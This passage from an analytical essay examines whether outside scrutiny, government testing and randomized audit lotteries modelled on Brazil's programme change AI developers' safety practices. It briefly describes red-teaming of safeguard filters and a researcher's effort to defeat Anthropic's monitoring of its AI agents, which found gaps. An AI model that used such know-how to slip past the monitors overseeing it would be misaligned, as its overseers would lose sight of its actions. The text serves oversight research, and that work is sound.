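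The two expected edits made the report more accurate, but they did not fix the survey. The lowest probability that employees could choose was "less than 50%", so someone who saw a 40% chance and someone who saw almost none would have given the same answer. The survey's title and wording also suggested that its purpose was to rule the danger out. METR recommended better questions and a larger sample. It agreed that the risk was very low, but it thought Anthropic's evidence was inadequate and relied instead on its own tests of the model and on the lack of any sign, after months of public use, that the model was automating research.

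Anthropic could also have vetoed the review's publication, though it did not, and it made no redactions. If developers sometimes use this right to block reviews that go badly, the published ones will make companies look more cooperative than they are. Brundage and colleagues note more generally that developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use confidential information.

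### Fixes after government testing

The British and American institutes have found faults in the models' safeguards, which matter more directly than the wording of a report. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), government testers examined early versions of the filters meant to block dangerous requests, including before the release of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They found weaknesses before and after release. Anthropic patched some of them and in one case redesigned part of the system instead of fixing only the reported weakness.

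OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a similar process. From May to August 2025, the British institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports on its safeguards against biological misuse. They met about once a week, and OpenAI strengthened prototypes between rounds of testing. Some reports led to changes in the product, and others to changes in enforcement or further training of the filters. The American institute found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. OpenAI fixed them within one business day, but the product was already on sale.

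The testers confirm the outline. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says the institute works with both companies to find and fix weaknesses, and refers readers to the companies' accounts for details. Those accounts do not date most of the fixes, so it is hard to say how many came before a release.

These cases are strong evidence of correction. In each, someone outside the company found and reported a specific fault, and the company changed what they had reported. It is hard to think of another reason why OpenAI would have repaired the two flaws in ChatGPT Agent on that day.

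Blog posts that describe testers' reports are much weaker evidence about how many faults the companies would have had without the testers. Suppose an institute reports 12 faults, 7 of which the company's own staff would have found before release. The institute then kept 5 faults from reaching the public. If the company also tested less because it expected the institute to do some of the work, and missed 3 other faults as a result, the net gain is 2. A blog post about the 12 reports cannot show whether the gain was 12, 5 or 2.

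Some of the faults may also have been hard for a real attacker to find. OpenAI gave the British testers information about its safeguards that the public does not have, and switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. This probably made the testing more productive, but it means the number of repairs overstates how many attacks they prevented.

Outside testing can also miss a serious problem close to the one under examination. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on Anthropic's human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms, which produced around 133 million exchanges. For part of that time, government testers were helping the company strengthen its filters, but trying to get past a filter does not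 reveal that it is switched off somewhere else. Anthropic disclosed the gap itself in its August 2026 risk report.

### Dates that rule out some explanations

Deterrence is harder to detect than correction, because the company acts before anyone reports a fault. Exact dates can at least rule out some explanations. The Federal Trade Commission's orders of 11 September 2025 on chatbots and children look like a good case, since several companies that received them introduced protections for teenagers around that time.

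OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI had announced their protections before the orders arrived, so the orders cannot have prompted those announcements. The companies may have acted because they expected the regulator to, which would be an anticipation effect. But the parents' lawsuits or the California bill on chatbots, both already under way, could also have been enough to prompt the announcements. To show that the companies anticipated the orders in particular, a researcher would need evidence that they knew about them beforehand, such as letters from the agency or internal emails.

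The date a researcher records also matters. A company might announce a feature in August and release it in October. Someone who looked only at the release date would credit a September order with a decision the company had already made.

Companies that received no order are not much help as a comparison. Anthropic is the obvious candidate, but a company with few teenage users has little to change, with or without an order. If Anthropic had changed nothing, that could be the reason. If it had introduced similar protections, it might have been reacting to its rivals' orders, the lawsuits or the California bill.

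OpenAI and Anthropic published their accounts of government testing on 12 September, one day after the orders. The orders are an unlikely cause here too, because the British institute published its own statement about both accounts, which suggests that the three had planned the release together. The California bill that became SB 53 is a more plausible influence. MLex's *OpenAI and Anthropic vulnerabilities found by US, UK safety institutes* (2025) notes that the disclosures came as the bill, which would require developers to disclose their safety testing, cleared its final stage in the legislature. This gave the companies a reason to show that voluntary testing worked. But the testing had taken place over the previous months, so the vote could have affected only what the companies said about it and when.

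Two more dated changes come from Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, whose version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and version 3.1 on 2 April. In its notes on version 3.1, Anthropic wrote that readers had pointed out two unclear passages, which it then clarified. Anthropic itself named the outside cause, as it did for the search it began after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face. It also said that neither clarification significantly changed the policy's substance, so this is a correction to a document.

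Version 3.2 followed on 29 April, two days after METR sent Anthropic its finished reviews. It gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to help oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the choice of reviewer. The timing alone does not show that METR's finished reviews prompted the change, since Anthropic was already moving in this direction, perhaps partly because of METR's earlier reviews. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect ten days before METR began the review in question, already had a section on external review, including how to select reviewers.

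According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), the trust could have requested an outside review of the August risk report but had not done so. A researcher who counted only policy changes would have recorded an increase in oversight in April, when the trust gained this power, even though nobody had used it by August.

### Weaker promises under heavy scrutiny

The most discouraging evidence concerns pledges to pause development. Several developers had promised to pause if their models approached certain danger thresholds and the safeguards were not ready. The Future of Life Institute found in its Summer 2026 index that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. These are among the most closely watched AI companies in the world, and reporters, evaluators and legislators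 were paying attention when the pledges changed.

The institute is not a neutral observer, since it has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic risk and several members of its panel share its concerns (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*). But anyone can check the basic finding against the companies' published policies. For example, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy contains an appendix on commitments related to competitors, which Anthropic kept in July in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

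Of the 86 important changes Zhu identified in version 3.0, 56 weakened, removed or relocated an existing commitment, 4 strengthened one and 26 were new. Anthropic explained at length why it had loosened its commitments to act alone, but it did not mention 27 of the changes, including the removal of a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might require stronger safeguards. Scrutiny may have helped prompt the company to explain the most noticeable change, but it did not lead to an equally clear account of the rest.

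This is good evidence against the strongest claim for scrutiny, that it is enough to hold companies to their voluntary promises, but it does not show that scrutiny has no effect. Competition among developers was intense and may have pushed all four towards weaker pledges. If all four would have dropped their pledges completely without scrutiny, and scrutiny led two of them to keep a weaker version, an observer would still see four companies retreating from their pledges.

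We cannot use less closely watched companies to infer what would otherwise have happened, because many had no such pledge to weaken. According to the index, Mistral and DeepSeek still need to publish a full safety framework. Comparing companies by the number of pledges they abandoned would therefore make these two look steadfast.

Scrutiny might even have contributed to the retreat from pause pledges. Zhu notes that California and the European Union now use safety frameworks to hold developers accountable, and the Federal Trade Commission has asked developers about their safety claims. A company that expects outsiders to hold it to every sentence has a reason to promise less. In Lyon and Maxwell's model of environmental reporting, pressure over selective disclosure similarly leads some companies to say less. There is no direct evidence that this happened with the pause pledges, but it would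 produce the same pattern of weaker promises under closer attention.

Weaker promises are not always worse for safety. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, its analysis of Anthropic's revision, the research organisation GovAI concludes that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company will not follow. If Anthropic would never have paused alone, the old pledge gave the public false reassurance. GovAI also worries that other companies will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return. If they do, the four companies' decisions are not independent, and counting them as four separate failures of scrutiny would exaggerate the evidence.

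Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the institute's survey was already influencing discussions inside the companies. As evidence, he noted that more than half of them (five of nine) had taken part, compared with very little interest at first. This suggests that some of the companies care about their grades. But Tegmark has an interest in the survey's success, and answering a questionnaire is much easier than keeping a promise to stop training a model.

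The pledges are also a poor guide to what companies do. Later in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each paused some of their training after incidents involving their own models, although both had already weakened their promises to do so. Records of pauses would be a better outcome to study than the wording of the pledges. They would have to include times when a company considered pausing but decided not to, which outsiders seldom hear about.

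## Arranging audits so that their effect can be measured

Changes in scrutiny that would let researchers measure its effect on AI developers rarely happen by accident, but auditors can create them by choosing at random which developers to audit. Brazil's government used a lottery to choose which municipalities to audit for more than a decade. It wanted to catch corrupt officials, but the lottery also gave researchers a large experiment.

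### Brazil's audit lottery

In 2003 Brazil's federal audit agency began picking municipalities by public lottery and checking how they had spent federal money. It held the draws alongside the national lottery and invited the press and political parties to watch. The agency also chose at random which projects to inspect, such as a new school or a purchase of medicine. Ten to fifteen auditors spent a week or two in each town, and the agency published their findings. By February 2015 it had carried out 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities.

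In *Exposing Corrupt Politicians*, Ferraz and Finan used the order of the draws to study 373 towns whose mayors could run for a second term in the 2004 election. The agency audited some of these towns before the election and the rest afterwards, so the researchers eventually knew how corrupt every mayor had been, even where voters had not. In towns with two violations, an audit before the election cut the mayor's chance of re-election by 7 percentage points, or 17%. In towns with a local radio station and no violations, it raised the chance by 17 percentage points. The average effect across all the towns was small and statistically insignificant, because good and bad reports had opposite effects.

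That study shows how voters responded. It is harder to tell whether mayors became more honest, because corruption comes to light only when auditors visit. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2017) solved this by using the 272 towns that the lottery had picked more than once. Within each draw from 2006 to 2013, it compared towns that had already been audited with towns facing their first audit. The previously audited towns had 8% fewer acts of corruption. Mismanagement, such as badly completed paperwork, hardly changed. The paper also tested whether mayors had simply learned to hide corruption better, and found no support for that explanation.

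The true effect was probably larger than 8%, because audits also reduced corruption in neighbouring towns, including some in the comparison group. In towns with an AM radio station, each audit of a neighbouring town reduced corruption by 7.5%.

AI developers would probably respond less than the mayors did, for two reasons. First, Avis and colleagues estimate that fear of legal consequences explains 72% of the fall in corruption, and AI evaluators cannot prosecute anyone. Second, the mayors did not know how often the agency would hold lotteries, so an audit may have led them to expect more audits. A developer with a contract for one audit a year already knows how many to expect, so the first would not have this effect.

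### Drawing lots for the order of audits

Suppose twelve AI developers each agree to be audited within two years. A lottery assigns six to the first year and six to the second. At the end of the first year, an evaluator runs the same tests at all twelve, and a researcher compares the two groups. Alternatively, the auditors could audit all twelve in the second year and compare the second audits of one group with the first audits of the other, as in Brazil.

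There are 924 ways to pick six companies from twelve, so a permutation test could give a *p*-value as low as 1/924. With one treated company, the minimum was 1/12. The test would also be better justified, because a lottery would actually have chosen the companies. The draw could happen to put most of the careful companies in the same year. To prevent this, the researcher could pair similar companies and draw one from each pair. That leaves 64 possible draws, so the minimum *p*-value would be 1/64, still well below the usual 5% threshold.

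Like the studies of workplace inspections by lottery, this design would miss much of the deterrent effect, because both groups would expect auditors.

All twelve companies would have to agree before the draw, because if a company could withdraw after seeing its date, the remaining groups would no longer be random. A government could impose the order instead, but if the law requires every developer to have an audit every year, as Illinois's will from 2028, only the month could be randomized. Someone trustworthy would also have to run the lottery. The nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues propose would be a sensible choice. It could revoke auditors' accreditation, and its standards would need government approval.

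### Drawing lots for what auditors examine

A lottery within a company needs only one willing developer. Auditors might examine a randomly chosen half of its model releases in depth and give the others a basic check. The researcher then compares the two halves.

Auditors could also choose at random which of the company's promises to examine. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) discusses how an outside reviewer could check whether a developer follows its own safety framework. One option is to translate the framework into a list of controls, which are specific measures a reviewer can verify. A promise to test for dangerous capabilities might become three controls, covering who runs the tests, when they finish and who approves the results. Auditors could examine a random half of the list in depth, then check the whole list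 a year later. They should keep using the original list, since a company could otherwise improve its score by deleting promises from its framework.

The researcher also has to decide when the company learns the lottery's result. If the company learns it only after finishing work on a release, the comparison shows whether it repairs the faults that auditors find. The researcher can measure deterrence only if the company knows the odds before it starts work.

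In an experiment in May 2009, Brazil's audit agency told 120 towns that it would audit 30 of them a year later, which raised their annual risk of an audit from about 5% to 25%. Zamboni and Litschig (2018), in *Audit Risk and Rent Extraction*, found that the share of purchasing decisions with signs of corruption fell by about 15 percentage points. The quality of health care did not change, although patients complained of missing doctors and closed clinics. Zamboni and Litschig suggest that the punishments explain the difference. Officials could go to prison for corrupt purchasing, and the paperwork made it fairly easy to prove. Health workers risked at most their jobs, and auditors could seldom prove that a clinic had closed early. Audits may likewise do little to make an AI developer keep a voluntary promise if breaking it carries no penalty and the promise is too vague to check.

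The developer and the evaluator would both have to agree to this kind of lottery, but neither should run it. As with the pollution auditors in Gujarat, the developer should have no say in who or what the draw selects.

### Arriving unannounced

Auditors can also choose the dates of their visits at random. The company knows that a visit will come within, say, six months, but not when. The researcher then compares surprise visits with scheduled ones on a measure such as the share of AI agents' activity that the company monitors. If that share is much higher on scheduled visits, the company is probably preparing for them. The researcher could also use company logs to check whether practices improve after a visit and how soon any improvement fades.

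The company would have to agree to a good deal of disruption. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that the company might have to make staff available at short notice or pause a large training run. Evaluators also need security checks and company laptops, which take time to arrange.

A permanent team of evaluators inside the company would avoid most of these problems, because only what it examines next would need to be a surprise. Charnock and colleagues favour continuous assessment because AI companies' systems change quickly. But a permanent team leaves no weeks without evaluators to use as a comparison, so the lottery has to determine what the team examines.

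### How many releases a study needs

Suppose a study measures days of safety testing before each release. Twelve companies with six releases each provide 72 observations, but testing times tend to be similar for releases from the same company. If the correlation between those times is 0.6, then 60% of the variation in testing time is between companies and 40% is within them.

If the lottery assigns whole companies, the researcher divides the number of observations by a figure called the design effect:

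1 + (6 − 1) × 0.6 = 1 + 5 × 0.6 = 4

The 72 releases therefore carry as much information as 18 independent ones.

Now suppose the lottery picks three of the six releases at every company. The researcher compares releases from the same company, so lasting differences between companies cancel out. Only the other 40% of the variation makes the estimate less certain, so the same 72 releases give as precise an estimate as 180 independent ones would (72 ÷ 0.4).

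The table shows the smallest effect that each design would have an 80% chance of detecting, if testing times have a standard deviation of 5 days.

| What the lottery assigns | Companies | Releases | Equivalent independent releases | Smallest detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole companies | 12 | 72 | 18 | 6.6 days |
| Releases within each company | 12 | 72 | 180 | 2.1 days |
| Releases within each company | 2 | 12 | 30 | 5.1 days |

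The last column is 28 divided by the square root of the number of equivalent releases. The 28 is 2.8 × 2 × 5, because an effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors to have an 80% chance of being detected, and the standard error is twice the standard deviation (5) divided by that square root. These figures are slightly too low for such small samples. With whole companies, the true threshold is nearer 7 days.

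Two willing companies could therefore provide a more precise estimate than a lottery among twelve whole companies, though the estimate would apply only to those two. This is encouraging, because few developers have committed to close outside examination. According to Charnock and colleagues, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies, while those of xAI and Microsoft have expressed general support.

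A study that randomly selects which commitments auditors examine in depth would need a long list of commitments. If one company has 80 commitments and meets half of those that auditors do not examine in depth, the study could reliably detect only a difference of at least about 31 percentage points.

### When audits affect the rest of the company

Spillovers can distort comparisons between a company's own releases, just as they distort comparisons between rivals, especially when the same people work on every release. Suppose audits add 4 days of testing to the examined releases and, because staff apply what they learned, 3 days to the others. Testing has risen by 3.5 days on average, but the difference between the two groups is only 1 day, which is too small to detect.

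If the company instead moves staff from the other releases to the examined ones, the comparison exaggerates the benefit. Something similar may have happened in Brazil. *Playing Whac-A-Mole in the Fight against Corruption*, by Lauletta, Rossi and Ruzzier, found that audited towns employed more people in their water services, which became less efficient. The paper argues that officials may switch to other kinds of corruption when an audit programme checks only some kinds.

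One way to reduce the problem is to choose at random which pieces of work to audit from among those that belong to separate teams, such as the security of model weights and tests for biological misuse. Another is to vary the share of releases that auditors examine. They could examine one in six at some companies and five in six at others, with companies assigned at random. If the unexamined releases differ between the two groups, the audits have affected work that nobody examined. But this comparison is between companies, so it would detect only a large spillover.

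### Access, publication and records

Evaluators need the same basic access to every release they compare. If they can test the examined releases but only read documents about the others, they will find more faults in the examined ones, even if the two groups are equally safe. Every release should therefore get the same check from people who do not know which ones the lottery chose.

Embedded assessments, in which evaluators have roughly the access of employees, come closest to providing this. Early examples were short. In March 2026 one METR researcher spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found that it was missing some agents' activity. Anthropic fixed the bug within 24 hours. That summer, METR and the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in, but they could not query the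 model involved. Charnock and colleagues recommend that companies grant requests for access by default and give reasons when they refuse. A study should record the refusals, because a company may be most reluctant to show its weakest areas.

The parties should agree on publication before anyone knows the results. Charnock and colleagues mention that an exit clause, which lets the developer block publication, might persuade more developers to take part. The clause could also ruin a study, because developers would be most likely to block disappointing reports. A reasonable compromise would let developers redact sensitive details but guarantee publication of the overall result.

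The researchers would also need the following records:

- the full list of releases or controls in the lottery, and what the lottery chose
- when the company learned the result
- when someone reported each fault, who found it, and when the company fixed it
- agent logs, incident reports and changes to agents' permissions, including from before the first audit

Homewood and colleagues add that reviewers can compare written procedures with staff interviews and technical systems. This would help distinguish controls that people use from those that are only written down. But a compliance review measures only whether a company keeps its promises. A company that promises little could do very well, so the study should also test the models.

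### Objections to a lottery

The most serious objection is that a lottery might leave a dangerous system unexamined. If auditors already have a specific reason to worry about a release, they should examine it and leave it out of the study, even though the results will then not apply to such cases. For the rest, they can give riskier releases a higher chance of being chosen, say 80% instead of 40%, and compare releases only with others that had the same chance. If the basic check reveals a serious fault in a release that the lottery did not choose, auditors should investigate immediately. The researcher should still count that release as unchosen, because moving it to the other group would make the unchosen releases look safer than they were.

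Qualified evaluators are also scarce, so some companies and releases will have to wait whether or not a lottery sets the order. A random order is still worse for safety than auditing the most worrying company first, if someone can tell which company that is.

Developers will also worry, with some reason, that audits will expose their secrets. Homewood and colleagues describe an insider at Amazon Web Services who noticed a weakness during a security review and later used it to access customer data at the bank Capital One. Company laptops and limits on copying reduce this risk. The study adds little further risk, because the statistician needs only each release's score and the lottery result. Legal exposure is harder to remove, since a court may order a company or evaluator to hand over its records.

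Finally, companies may learn the pattern of the audits. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022), in *Slippery Fish*, ran a randomised trial with vendors in Chile who were illegally selling fish. Mystery shoppers checked what the vendors sold between official visits. The official visits were less effective when they followed a predictable schedule, and also when they were more frequent. According to the Cato Institute's *Slippery Fish*, frequent visits helped vendors learn the inspectors' routine sooner, and they responded by hiding or freezing the fish.

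More audits could teach an AI developer which logs evaluators read and which questions they ask, so auditors should vary their tests. They should also keep the odds of a visit the same every week, so that a company cannot relax after one. Brazil's audit lottery did not keep the odds constant, because it exempted a town that had just been audited from the next several draws. Evaluators could also test a developer's public models through ordinary customer accounts, as mystery shoppers do.
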